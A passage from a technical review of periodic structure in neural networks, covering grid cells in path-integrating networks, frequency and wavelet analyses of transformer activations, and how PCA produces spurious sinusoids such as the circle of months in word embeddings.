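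Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of leaky dynamics on predictive path integration accuracy*, use those widths, 20 and 40 centimetres, in a square room 220 centimetres wide. They changed the network's timing by adding a leak, which makes each unit keep a fraction $1-\alpha$ of its old activity at every step. In the linearised network, this turns an eigenvalue $\lambda$ into $1-\alpha+\alpha\lambda$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, an undamped rotation with a period of ten steps would become a damped one with a period of about 105. The leak made the hexagons more regular and the position estimates more accurate. By the calculation above, however, the preferred spatial wavelength depends only on the place-cell targets, not on the leak.

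### The dispute over the readout

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, argued that such results explain little about why brains have grid cells. Dorrell and Whittington summarise two of the complaints: grids appeared only after the settings were fine-tuned, and many place cells that are more realistic do not produce grids in this framework because they lack the preferred wavelength. If so, the lattice's period came mainly from the experimenter's choice of target rather than from path integration.

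Sorscher and colleagues replied, and two more rebuttals from Schaeffer's side followed. The reply rests on a mathematical analysis showing that path integration produces grids if the implementation meets certain conditions. Tang and colleagues think this analysis clarified the controversy. Zhang and colleagues list two conditions: non-negative firing rates, and place-cell inputs with a positive centre and a negative surround. The analysis answers the charge that the grids were an accident of a few settings. It is also compatible with Schaeffer and colleagues' central observation, because it explains why grids can vanish when the conditions fail.

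It is still unclear whether the brain meets these conditions. Dorrell and Whittington don't think the need for fine-tuning rules the theory out, because evolution or development could have found the right settings. They take the objections about place cells more seriously. Plain Gaussians fit recorded place cells better than Gaussians with a negative ring, and there is currently no evidence for the link between place and grid cells that the theory needs.

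Tang and colleagues' experiments give further reason to doubt that hexagonal units alone indicate path integration. They trained a network on the same kind of ringed place cells but without movement, giving it only a set of separate locations to encode. Hexagonal units still appeared, but they disappeared when the researchers allowed negative activity or stopped penalising dense activity.

Other networks develop hexagonal firing patterns without the ringed targets. Xu and colleagues used plain Gaussian place cells and rescaled the velocity input so that a centimetre of movement changes the network's activity by the same amount in every direction. Hexagons appeared with several different nonlinearities. Schaeffer and colleagues later combined path integration with a limit on total activity and rewards for keeping different positions distinct, and their trained network developed several modules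 of grid cells. These results make it less likely that hexagons depend on one peculiar readout, but each method imposes other constraints in its place.

### What path integration adds

Dorrell and Whittington argue that critics and defenders focused too much on the hexagons. Real grid cells in one module have aligned lattices that differ only by a shift. Networks that encode position without updating it from movement tend to produce two groups of lattices rotated 30 degrees from each other. Adding path integration aligns them. Alignment is inefficient for encoding alone, because two places that produce the same response in one cell then produce the same response across its whole module. But it makes updating easy, because an active cell and a movement together determine which cell in the module should fire next.

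They conclude that grid cells are an efficient, biologically feasible code for position that also supports path integration. Several modules emerge only if the training objective also stops rewarding a network for separating places that are already easy to tell apart. That last requirement comes from Dorrell's own earlier model, so the reviewers are partly defending their own theory. The evidence on alignment is stronger because it comes from several groups whose networks had different targets and constraints.

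Schøyen and colleagues and Pettersen and colleagues found that standard recurrent networks contain striped units as well as hexagonal grid cells, and that the striped units seem to do the path integration. The networks can keep track of position without their grid cells, which matters for any attempt to infer a mechanism from periodic units. According to a later analysis by Chu and colleagues, the striped units split the problem into two one-dimensional ones, each tracking movement in one direction around a ring, and the hexagonal units are built from the striped ones because the training target favors hexagonal patterns.

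Brains appear to work differently from trained networks. In mice, removing a type of receptor from the brain region containing grid cells disrupted those cells but not other spatial cells, and impaired path integration. Grid modules in the brain also include cells that respond to both position and heading, and their measured connections match a circuit that shifts the active spot across the lattice as the animal moves. No trained network has yet reproduced that circuit.

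## Filtering activations across tokens and layers

The eigenvalues of a linear recurrent network show how quickly its state can vary. A transformer has no recurrent matrix, so researchers look for slow and fast behaviour by filtering its activations. They treat one unit's values at successive tokens as a signal, split it into frequency bands, and check what information each band contains.

### Splitting a unit into slow and fast parts

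Suppose a unit's activations over eight tokens are 3, 1, 3, 1, 7, 5, 7, 5. If we take the Fourier transform, set the fastest frequency to zero and transform back, we get 2, 2, 2, 2, 6, 6, 6, 6. The part we removed is 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, and the two parts add up to the original list. In a real text, the slow part might follow the topic while the fast part distinguishes nouns from verbs.

The result depends on which frequencies the slow band includes. If it keeps only the constant and the one-cycle wave, the slow part becomes 3.0, 1.6, 1.6, 3.0, 5.0, 6.4, 6.4, 5.0. The fourth value has already risen, although the unit changes only at the fifth token. The filter uses all eight tokens, so a filtered value can contain information from later tokens that a text-generating model has not yet processed.

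Tamkin and colleagues brought this method to language models, using BERT with 512-token windows. Their waves are cosines, and wave $k$ completes $k/2$ cycles over the window.

| Band | Waves | Period in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 1 | 1,024 or constant |
| Mid-low | 2 to 8 | 128 to 512 |
| Middle | 9 to 33 | 31 to 114 |
| Mid-high | 34 to 129 | 8 to 30 |
| High | 130 to 511 | 2 to 8 |

Probes identified parts of speech best from the high band, dialogue acts (such as questions and statements) best from a middle band, and topics best from the low band. Embeddings filtered to suit one task did poorly on the other two.

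Some of this pattern would appear in any network. A linear probe that reads one token at a time computes a score $w\cdot x_t + b$. The high band excludes the constant wave, so $x_t$ averages to zero over the window and the average score is $b$ for every text. The probe therefore can't give the tokens of a sports article consistently higher scores for "sports" than the tokens of other articles. The low band keeps only two numbers per unit for the whole window, so its vectors for neighbouring words are nearly identical, and a probe can't distinguish a noun from the verb beside it.

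The successes are more informative than the failures, but a low-pass filter averages over many tokens, and averaging simple word vectors would also reveal a document's topic. So the experiment is better evidence about the time scales of language than about how BERT processes it.

Tamkin and colleagues also put the filters into the model during training. Their prism layer divides BERT's last hidden state into five equal segments and passes each one through a different band filter. This improved results on tasks above the word level. Skeptric's blog post *Language Through Prism* describes it as strange that all the scores, with or without the prism, were far below the state of the art. NeurIPS published the work, and one of its reviewers asked why the prism version did worse than BERT outside positions 200 to 300 in one experiment. The prism layer shows that a model can work with units restricted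 to particular time scales, but not that an ordinary BERT divides its units this way.

### What a fixed filter assumes

The periods of these bands are measured in tokens, and tokens carry different amounts of meaning. Eight tokens may cover a whole clause of plain English or only part of a chemical name. A band with periods of 8 to 30 tokens can therefore pick up clauses in one text and single terms in another, and changing the tokenizer also changes what the band picks up.

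A spectrum of a whole window is also easiest to interpret when the signal is stationary, meaning that its statistics stay the same along the sequence. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether activations in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B are stationary. They compared the activation at each token with those 5 to 20 tokens earlier. The similarity at a given distance varied with position in the text, so the activations were not stationary.

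They also estimated how many directions the activations use at each position. If $\lambda_i$ is the share of squared length along direction $i$, the estimate is

$$d = \frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

Equal shares along ten perpendicular directions give $d = 10$, whereas one dominant direction gives $d$ near 1. In real texts, $d$ rose steadily with position, but it stayed nearly constant when the positions within each text were shuffled. A single spectrum of the whole text therefore mixes the sparse early part with the denser later part.

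Another problem is that many transformers produce a far larger activation at the first token than anywhere else. This spike has equal power at every frequency, so it can hide a real rhythm. Suppose a unit's activation follows a sine wave of amplitude 1 that completes a whole number of cycles over 512 tokens. The wave alone produces a peak with power 65,536. Adding 1,000 to the first activation gives every frequency a power of at least 1,000,000, and the wave then raises the power at its own frequency by less than 7 percent.

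The remedy is to drop the first token before the transform, and two of the studies below do something similar. Bao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations*, remove the special start token and rescale the remaining attention weights. Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, leave out the first position when they measure the dimension of hidden states, and the first five when they plot trajectories or compare phases.

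### Separating the predictable from the new

Lubana and colleagues' own tool, Temporal Feature Analysis, replaces the frequency cutoff with a learnt prediction. It writes each activation as

$$x_t = x_{p,t} + x_{n,t},$$

where $x_{p,t}$ is the predictable part and $x_{n,t}$ the novel part. A small attention layer, trained for this purpose, builds the predictable part from the activations at earlier tokens. A sparse autoencoder then encodes what is left. The current activation helps to choose which earlier tokens the attention layer uses, so this is not quite a forecast made before the token arrives.

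An activation can be predictable without varying slowly. One that alternates 1, −1, 1, −1 varies as fast as possible, so a Fourier filter puts it in the high band, but its value two tokens earlier predicts it perfectly. The new method uses only earlier tokens. Its prediction can change abruptly when a story moves to a new scene, whereas a low-pass filter blurs the change across the tokens before and after it.

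In practice the two divisions largely matched. Lubana and colleagues took a Fourier transform of Gemma's activations over short stories and split the spectrum at a tenth of the highest frequency, with about half of the signal on each side. They then compared the pattern of similarities between tokens in each half with the pattern in the learnt codes, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Code | Similarity to slow half | Similarity to fast half |
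|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoders | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.54 |

The description of this comparison doesn't mention excluding the first token. A spike there would put about nine tenths of its power into the fast half, so some of what is labeled fast in the table may come from a single large value.

On web text, the predictable part made up about 80 percent of the reconstruction by length but explained only 17 percent of the variance, against 66 percent for the novel part. Much of it is therefore probably a component that hardly changes from token to token. But it also reflects the events in a text. In 50 generated stories with marked events, the predictable codes of two tokens were much more similar when the tokens came from the same event than when they came from different events. Ordinary autoencoders mostly grouped tokens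 by the word itself.

The causal evidence is weaker. Lubana and colleagues gave Gemma a sequence of words generated by a random walk on a three-by-three grid, where each place was named by an unrelated word. The model learned from context which words could follow which. Replacing the predictable code of the last token with that of another place changed the next-word predictions appropriately for four of the nine places. For two of those four, editing the novel part worked as well.

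The split also depends on training. In Llama, the novel part sometimes suddenly began to do all of the reconstruction, and the predictable part stopped contributing, until Lubana and colleagues changed the rule for choosing active features. The problem recurred at a layer about four fifths of the way through the model. The researchers think later layers may discard context that is no longer needed to predict the next word.

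### Rewarding features that last

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, build in time more simply. They reserve a fifth of an autoencoder's features for high-level information and train those features to be similar at adjacent tokens. If $z_t^{(i)}$ is the vector of high-level features at token $t$ of text $i$, and $s$ is cosine similarity, one half of the added loss averages

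$$-\log \frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_j \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

over the texts in a batch. The other half does the same with the roles of the two tokens exchanged. The loss is small when a token's features resemble those of its neighbour more than those of tokens from other texts. Without the comparison to other texts, the features could satisfy the rule by never changing.

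This differs from a low-pass filter because it sets no minimum period and doesn't smooth the activations themselves. A feature may stay on for a whole paragraph, then switch off from one token to the next. When Bhalla and colleagues joined passages on different subjects, the strongest features changed sharply near the joins. Some features from one passage kept firing in the next, which they interpret as the model retaining earlier context.

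The method separates smoother features from jumpier ones but leaves their average smoothness about the same. Bhalla and colleagues measured the largest jump of each active feature relative to the change in the model's activations. In Gemma 2 2B, the high-level features scored 0.10, compared with 0.15 for the corresponding group in an autoencoder with the same split but no temporal loss. The remaining features became jumpier, scoring 0.15 compared with 0.12. The average over all features was 0.13, the same as in a standard autoencoder. Reconstruction was barely worse, and probes predicted the subject of a question and the identity of the passage more accurately from this autoencoder than from the others, with little or no loss for parts of speech.

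The distance between paired tokens affects what the features represent. In the small model Pythia-160m, pairing each token with a random one up to about 25 tokens back raised accuracy at identifying the passage by 0.11 and lowered accuracy at identifying parts of speech by 0.10. The time scale of these features therefore comes partly from the training rule, so finding slow features in such an autoencoder is not independent evidence that the language model itself separates slow features from fast ones.

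One feature plot also shows a real rhythm, with some features rising and falling once per answer option in a multiple-choice biology question. This periodicity comes from the layout of the question. Features that respond to the start of each option would produce it without any oscillator in the model.

### A basis taken from attention

A fixed basis of cosines treats neighbouring tokens as close and distant ones as far apart. Bao and colleagues let attention decide instead. For each layer they average the attention weights over heads and over both directions, which gives a single weight $W_{ij}$ linking tokens $i$ and $j$. They then form the graph Laplacian $L = D - W$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ contains each token's total weight. For any list of values $x$, one per token,

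$$x^\top L\, x = \sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,(x_i - x_j)^2 .$$

The sum is small when strongly linked tokens have similar values. The eigenvectors of $L$, ordered by eigenvalue, run from smooth to rough patterns and replace the Fourier waves. The fixed cosine basis that Tamkin and colleagues used is exactly the special case in which each token is linked only to its immediate neighbours, with equal weights, so that the links depend only on position.

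The same activations can vary quickly in one basis and slowly in the other. For example, suppose four tokens have values 1, 5, 1, 5. If neighbours are linked with weight 1, the sum of squared differences across links is $3 \times 16 = 48$, so the pattern is rough. If attention instead links the first token to the third and the second to the fourth, the sum is zero, and the pattern is as smooth as possible. The graph basis can therefore handle uneven spacing, but its frequencies don't correspond to a fixed number of tokens, and the basis changes with every text and layer.

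Bao and colleagues used this to study how Llama 3.2 3B represents number sequences. Most of their sequences came from the rule $x_{t+1} = r x_t(1-x_t)$, which settles into cycles of length 2, 4, 8 and so on as $r$ increases, and then becomes chaotic. They wrote each value as a three-digit number followed by a comma, so that each number and each comma was one token. They ran 20 sequences of each type at lengths from 100 to 2,000 tokens.

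At longer lengths, the type of sequence clearly affected the graph spectra. Constant and short-cycle sequences gave well-connected attention graphs and smooth hidden states. Chaotic sequences gave graphs with separate clusters, and hidden states with more of their power in the rougher half of the spectrum. For cycles of 32 and 64 numbers, connectivity at first fell as it did for chaotic sequences, then began to rise at about 300 and 400 tokens respectively. A cycle of 64 numbers takes 128 tokens, so its connectivity began to rise after about three repetitions.

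Shuffling the numbers within a sequence, which leaves the token counts unchanged, greatly weakened these differences. The spectra therefore reflect the order of the numbers, not just their variety. Similarly, with a cycle of two numbers, the hidden states of the commas split into two groups that alternated with the cycle, although every comma is the same token.

Controls with hidden states alone, or attention alone, showed the same broad trends but separated the types of sequence less clearly, so an attention-derived basis helps here but isn't essential. Using it is also partly circular, because the model computes its attention weights from the same hidden states whose smoothness Bao and colleagues measure. They say that their spectra don't establish a causal mechanism, and they suggest deleting bands of graph frequencies to test which ones matter.

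### A search for components that handle periodic series

Roger and colleagues deleted model components without using a frequency basis. They adapted Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to forecast numerical series by training its input and output layers and leaving the language-trained layers in between unchanged. They then zeroed the output of each of its 448 attention heads and 28 multilayer perceptrons, one at a time, and measured the rise in loss on five kinds of periodic series, including sine, square and sawtooth waves. The controls were white noise, random walks, constants and straight trends.

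| Component removed | Rise in loss, periodic | Rise in loss, controls |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, layer 1 | 5.75 | 2.31 |
| Head 4, layer 1 | 4.50 | 0.69 |
| Head 0, layer 20 | 3.40 | 0.13 |
| Head 6, layer 13 | 3.35 | 2.56 |
| Both layer 1 components | 15.50 | 2.38 |
| Both layer 1 components and head 0, layer 20 | 18.55 | 3.69 |

Removing the two layer 1 components together did 51 percent more damage on periodic series than the sum of their separate effects, while the damage on controls was slightly less than the sum. None of the other 27 pairs that Roger and colleagues tested passed their 20 percent threshold for such an interaction. They describe head 0 in layer 20 as the most selective component, but head 4 in layer 1 scores higher on their measure of selectivity, the difference between the two columns (3.81 against 3.28).

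The controls are not quite fair. Even the intact model can't predict white noise or the next step of a random walk very well, so its loss on those series has less room to rise. Constants and straight trends are better controls because they are predictable but don't oscillate. It would help to see their results separately.

Roger and colleagues also removed the five most selective components from the original language model and tested it on 2,000 Wikipedia passages. The loss rose by 4.53 on average, so the probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 90. They contrast this with a rise of at most 0.04 from removing any single head, but the group of five includes the layer 1 perceptron, so the comparison doesn't show that the components work as a circuit on text. The worst-affected passages tended to be lists and repeated sentence patterns, and the least affected were dense prose.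 Even on dense prose the loss rose by 1.5 to 2, so these components do much more than handle repetition.

Roger and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and note that not all of the damaged passages are obviously repetitive. A model could produce all of these results without containing a sinusoid. It can continue a periodic series by finding the last place where similar values occurred and copying what came next, and the same procedure would work for a list of award categories.

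### Wavelets across layers

The transform can also run across layers. Chakrabarti and colleagues follow one word through the network and compare its literal and metaphorical uses, as in "The weight crushed the box" and "The news crushed her hopes". They average the difference between the literal and metaphorical updates over all pairs and layers to get one direction, then project the word's residual stream onto it. This gives one number per layer for each sentence, and they apply a Morlet wavelet transform to that sequence.

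Their measure, conditional scale entropy, describes how evenly the energy spreads over the scales. If $W(a,b)$ is the wavelet coefficient at scale $a$ and layer position $b$, then

$$p(a\mid b) = \frac{W(a,b)^2}{\sum_{a'} W(a',b)^2}, \qquad H(b) = -\sum_a p(a\mid b)\log p(a\mid b).$$

The entropy is zero when one scale has all the energy and largest when all scales have equal amounts. Across 25 sentence pairs, metaphors had higher entropy over a continuous range of layers in all five models tested, from GPT-2 Small to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-oss. In GPT-2 Medium, the range was positions 5 to 13 of 24 (p = 0.007 after correction for testing many positions). The other four models had p-values below 0.001.

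The differences are small. In GPT-2 Medium, entropy lies between 2.2 and 3.1, and metaphor raised it by an average of 0.017, or less than 1 percent, in the significant range. At its peak, the difference was about 0.34 standard deviations of the differences within pairs. It was 0.17 standard deviations for 200 pairs from an annotated corpus of ordinary English, which were tested only on GPT-2 Medium. If the differences are normally distributed, the metaphor has the higher entropy in about 57 percent of these corpus pairs.

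Two controls support a link with metaphor. In the first, ten pairs of literal sentences that differed in complexity gave an average difference of −0.0005. The second used ten sets of three sentences with the same meaning, two metaphorical and one literal, such as "She is a lightning bolt", "She is a speeding bullet" and "She is very fast". Both metaphors differed from the literal version but not from each other.

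The first control is weaker than it looks because Chakrabarti and colleagues fitted the direction to the metaphor pairs and then reused it for the complexity pairs. Fitting a new direction to the complexity pairs, or to metaphor pairs with randomly exchanged labels, would show how much entropy difference fitting alone produces. Abstractness could also explain the entropy difference. These models process text from left to right, so the only context before "crushed" is "The weight" or "The news". The difference in that pair must come from the subject, which is a physical object in only one of the sentences.

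Chakrabarti and colleagues prove that multiplying all the updates by the same number leaves the entropy unchanged. From this they conclude that a difference in entropy can't come from the size of the update at any single layer, but that doesn't follow. Suppose one layer's update affects only scale 1 and another's affects only scale 2, with equal energy, so the entropy is 0.69. Doubling the first update alone makes the energies 4 to 1 and lowers the entropy to 0.50. A change in one layer can therefore look like a change in coordination across layers.

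The short layer axis causes more trouble. In a 32-layer model, scales span at most five octaves, from one layer to 32, and only four are usable because a wave needs at least two layers per cycle. Chakrabarti and colleagues use 33 whole-number scales for such a model, but 17 of them (17 to 33) lie within a single octave, where neighbouring wavelets are nearly the same. The entropy therefore includes much of the slow variation many times over.

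Wide wavelets also extend past the first and last layers. The bell-shaped part of a Morlet wavelet at scale $a$ falls to 37 percent of its height at $1.41a$ layers from the centre. In GPT-2 Medium, even the middle layer is 12 layers from either end, so wavelets at all scales above 8 reach the constant values that the researchers added beyond the data, which makes the location of the effect uncertain. In GPT-2 Large and GPT-oss, the significant range starts at position 0, where no layer has acted yet and the word's vector is nearly identical in both sentences. The difference there must come from later layers that the wide wavelets also cover.

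Comparing two sentences in the same model partly controls for differences in weights between layers, since both sentences pass through the same weights, but it doesn't show that the order of the layers matters. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite work in which models lost little performance when researchers skipped or reordered middle layers. Repeating the analysis with the updates in shuffled order would test whether the wavelets add anything to a plain comparison of update sizes. Chakrabarti and colleagues also propose a causal test, in which they would suppress particular scales during a run and check whether the model still handles the metaphor.

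## Sinusoids that need no periodic computation

Fourier and wavelet analyses describe data with waves that the analyst picked beforehand. Principal component analysis assumes no waves, but its components can still turn out to be sinusoids when the model does no periodic computation. This can happen in two ways. Sometimes the analysis itself produces the wave from data in which nothing oscillates. In other cases the vectors do lie on a circle or a rippled curve, but only because the model has copied a regularity in its training text.

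### One bump in two places

Suppose a unit in a language model responds once per sentence, to the verb, with activations of 1, 2 and 1. In half of the sentences the response peaks at the third of seven tokens, and in the other half at the fifth:

| Verb position | Activation at tokens 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Early | 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Late | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 |

With only two different lists, PCA finds one component, which is the difference between them: 0, −1, −2, 0, 2, 1, 0. It dips once and rises once, like one cycle of a wave, although the unit only ever produced a single bump.

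More shifts produce more sinusoids. Konstantin (2012) made 1,000 copies of one random vector, shifted each by a random distance and applied PCA. The leading components were nearly pure sines and cosines, because evenly spread shifts make the covariance between two positions depend only on the distance between them, as in the four seasons example.

Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) describes this problem in neuroscience. A phantom oscillation is a sinusoidal principal component found in data that contain no oscillation. Small shifts between recordings can cause it, as can smoothness alone. If a signal changes slowly and its statistics stay the same over time, its values are similar at nearby times but not at distant ones, so the covariance again depends mostly on distance. Dyer and Kording's commentary on Shinn's work, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t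 always the best* (2023), points out that very different datasets can therefore have similar components. It also mentions that jPCA, a method for finding rotations in neural recordings, has found rotations where there were none.

### The principal components of a random walk

A random walk is an even simpler case, in which each position is the previous one plus a random step, $x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t$. In many dimensions, two random steps are almost perpendicular (in 10,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.01). If every step has length 1, then by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between two positions is almost equal to the number of steps between them.

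A walk along the edges of a cube from one corner to the opposite one shows the effect in three steps. It passes through (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). The scores of these four points are 0.85, 0.35, −0.35, −0.85 on the first principal component and 0.35, −0.35, −0.35, 0.35 on the second. Plotting the second set of scores against the first gives a U. No coordinate of the walk ever decreases, although someone who saw only the plot might think that a quantity had fallen and then recovered.

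Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, work out the general case. Let $S$ be the matrix that turns positions into steps by subtracting from each position the one before. The positions are then $S^{-1}$ times the steps. Since the steps are nearly perpendicular, the table of dot products between positions is $(S^\top S)^{-1}$, apart from the centring. Away from the ends, $S^\top S$ doubles each entry of a list and subtracts its two neighbours, and a cosine $u_t = \cos\theta t$ passes through this operation with only its size changed:

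$$2u_t - u_{t-1} - u_{t+1} = 2(1-\cos\theta)\,u_t .$$

For $n$ positions, the waves that fit the ends have $\theta = \pi k/n$. Inverting the matrix inverts the eigenvalues, so component $k$ has

$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{2\,(1-\cos(\pi k/n))} \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2k^2}, \qquad \text{share of variance} \approx \frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

The 6 comes from the sum of $1/k^2$ over all $k$, which is $\pi^2/6$. (The paper divides at one point by the variance of the uncentred walk, $n(n+1)/2$, which would give the first component only 20 percent. Centring reduces the total to $(n^2-1)/6$, and the shares then come out as above.)

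| Component | Cycles over the whole walk | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | 60.8% |
| 2 | 1 | 15.2% |
| 3 | 1½ | 6.8% |
| 4 | 2 | 3.8% |

The first 12 components account for about 95 percent of the variance. A plot of any two of them is a Lissajous curve, the path of a point whose two coordinates are sinusoids. Plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves very closely. A walk in five dimensions still looks random in the plots from *the purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, but one in 500 dimensions follows a smooth arch from left to right.

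Spurious sinusoids of this kind need a signal that stays correlated with its past for much of the window. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied random walks in which each step includes a pull towards the origin, equal to a fraction $\alpha$ of the distance to it. Such a walk behaves like a free one for about $1/(\alpha(2-\alpha))$ steps, which is 500 steps for $\alpha = 0.001$ but only about five for $\alpha = 0.1$. In 1,000-step simulations with $\alpha = 0.1$, the Lissajous curves were unrecognisable.

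### Plots of training runs and layers

Researchers often record a network's weights during training and plot the first two principal components to see the path the weights took. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein did this for ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. Over 1,500 steps in the middle of training, the curves looked almost identical to those of a random walk, except that the first component had more variance, as it would if the walk also drifted in one direction. Yet ResNet-50 was learning, since it ended with 71 percent accuracy on ImageNet. Because a learning network and a random walk can produce nearly the same plot, a smooth arch in such a plot is not evidence of distinct phases in training.

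Plots across layers have the same weakness. Each transformer layer adds its update to the residual stream, so the stream carries earlier updates forward, and it has far more dimensions than the model has layers. If the 12 updates in a small transformer were equally long and pointed in unrelated directions, the first principal component across layers would hold 61 percent of the variance and the second 16 percent. *The purposeful drunkard* describes plots of this sort that people had read as two behaviours, one growing with depth and the other peaking in the middle layers before returning to its starting level, but a random walk produces both.

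Such plots can still be useful alongside an independent measurement. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) follows small transformers that learn to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. PCA on the networks' outputs at 2,203 checkpoints gives curves with turning points, which the researchers take to show that a network first approaches a general solution and then moves away from it. Aware of the Lissajous problem, they trust the turning points only because the loss on unfamiliar problems shows the same trend. This loss was lowest at step 9,200 of 150,000 for a network trained on 64 problems, and at step 34,400 for one trained on 512.

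Some turning points are still worth examining. According to one reply to *the purposeful drunkard*, if training does go through stages, the second principal component tends to turn at the midpoint of that development, which can be far from the halfway step of training. The commenter had only a partial proof and advised treating the idea with caution.

### Months on a circle

The vectors for the months of the year form a circle. This circle appears in simple word embeddings as well as in large language models, and Karkada and colleagues derive it from how often words appear near one another.

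Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ close together in a text, and $P_i$ the overall frequency of word $i$. The derivation uses the table

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)},$$

which is 0 for words that meet as often as chance predicts and 0.67 for words that meet twice as often. Embedding methods such as word2vec learn vectors whose dot products approximate this table. Up to a rotation, each coordinate of the embeddings is therefore an eigenvector of $M$ multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

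Now assume translation symmetry, so that the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them. January and February then have the same entry as November and December. The table for the 12 months is circulant, its eigenvectors are waves round the year, and month $n$ has the coordinates

$$\Big(a_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{12},\; a_1\sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{12},\; a_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi n}{12},\; a_2\sin\tfrac{4\pi n}{12},\;\dots\Big), \qquad a_k = \sqrt{\lambda_k/6}.$$

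As in the example of the seasons, the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ are the Fourier transform of the table's first column.

The first two coordinates put the months on a circle. They also have the most variance, provided that the association between months fades smoothly with the interval. For example, if it halves with every month of separation, the eigenvalues give these shares:

| Cycles per year | Share of variance (cosine and sine together) |
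|---|---|
| 1 | 43.9% |
| 2 | 21.8% |
| 3 | 13.5% |
| 4 to 6 | 20.9% |

A third dimension adds a wave with two cycles per year, which bends the circle into the shape of a saddle.

Karkada and colleagues tested the prediction on embeddings from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and on the language model Gemma 2 2B, and the shapes agreed well in both. They had to leave out "May" when fitting the components of the word embeddings because the word has another common meaning. Context lets Gemma distinguish the two meanings, and its representations of the months become more circular in later layers. The theory predicts the absolute size of the waves less well. It assumes that $M$ has no negative eigenvalues, but about half of the real table's eigenvalues are negative.

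The circle can therefore form without calendar arithmetic, as long as neighbouring months tend to occur together in text. A language model may still use the circle for arithmetic, but the shape alone is not enough to establish that.

### Years on an open curve

Years have a similar symmetry but don't wrap round. Suppose the association between two years falls off exponentially, as $e^{-|\Delta x|/\sigma}$, with the whole period scaled to run from −1 to 1. Karkada and colleagues show that the components are still sines and cosines, but the ends of the period determine their frequencies. For instance, the frequencies $k$ of the odd-numbered components satisfy $\tan k = -\sigma k$.

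With $\sigma = 1$, the first three components complete about 0.65, 1.05 and 1.56 cycles over the period. Since the first doesn't complete a cycle, the curve never closes. The first two components form an arch, and the faster ones add ripples, the same ringing as in Haiku's character counts. As $\sigma$ grows, the cycle counts approach ½, 1 and 1½, as in the random walk. The mathematics is the same in both cases because similarity declines steadily with separation.

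Departures from the ideal curve have traceable causes. The word embeddings have kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers so heavily that those years are no longer interchangeable with others. Gemma splits numbers into single-digit tokens, so its vectors for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are unusually similar. This adds a repetition every hundred years that comes from tokenization rather than history.

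### Removing the sentences that name two months

The circle of months does not depend on months appearing together in the text. Karkada and colleagues set all the entries between months to zero in the co-occurrence table for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, then built embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order.

Other words had preserved the information. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" the other way round. In the researchers' model of this, word $i$ becomes more or less common with the time of year $t$, according to $P(i\mid t) = P(i)\,(1+g(t-t_i))$, where $t_i$ is the word's own season. Averaging over the year gives

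$$P(i,j) = P(i)P(j)\,\big[1 + K(t_i - t_j)\big],$$

where $K$ depends only on the difference between the two seasons. Translation symmetry then covers all seasonal words, and the months are only 12 of them.

An example shows why the deletion has so little effect. Suppose 1,000 words each rise and fall by 40 percent over the year, following a cosine. Then $K$ is a cosine of height 0.08, and the eigenvalue of the yearly wave is about $1000 \times 0.04 = 40$. The block for the 12 months contributes an eigenvalue of $12 \times 0.04 = 0.48$. Zeroing that block changes the large eigenvectors by about one percent, and the months keep their positions because the entries linking them to the other 988 words remain.

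The number of dimensions also matters. An embedding with as many dimensions as words could reproduce the zeros exactly, but one with fewer keeps only the strongest patterns, which many words share. In a smaller test, the 12 months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" did not help. So the training text could still be the source of a circle even if the words on it rarely occur together.

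### Chords and stars

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the result to other symmetries in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. They prove that if a group of rearrangements leaves the table $M$ unchanged, the embedding coordinates are entries of the group's irreducible representations. These are the matrices that take the place of frequencies in networks for permutations. For a cycle of 12 months, the entries are ordinary sinusoids.

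Their musical example uses the 24 major and minor triads in 371 Bach chorales. Moving every chord up by the same interval, or exchanging major and minor by inversion, should leave the statistics roughly the same. A table with both symmetries built in explained 82.2 percent of the variance in the real table with 19 adjustable parameters, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close. The leading wave makes five cycles over the 12 semitones, so a chord moves 150 degrees per semitone. A fifth is seven semitones, or 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart are therefore next to each other, and the plot shows the circle of fifths from music theory.

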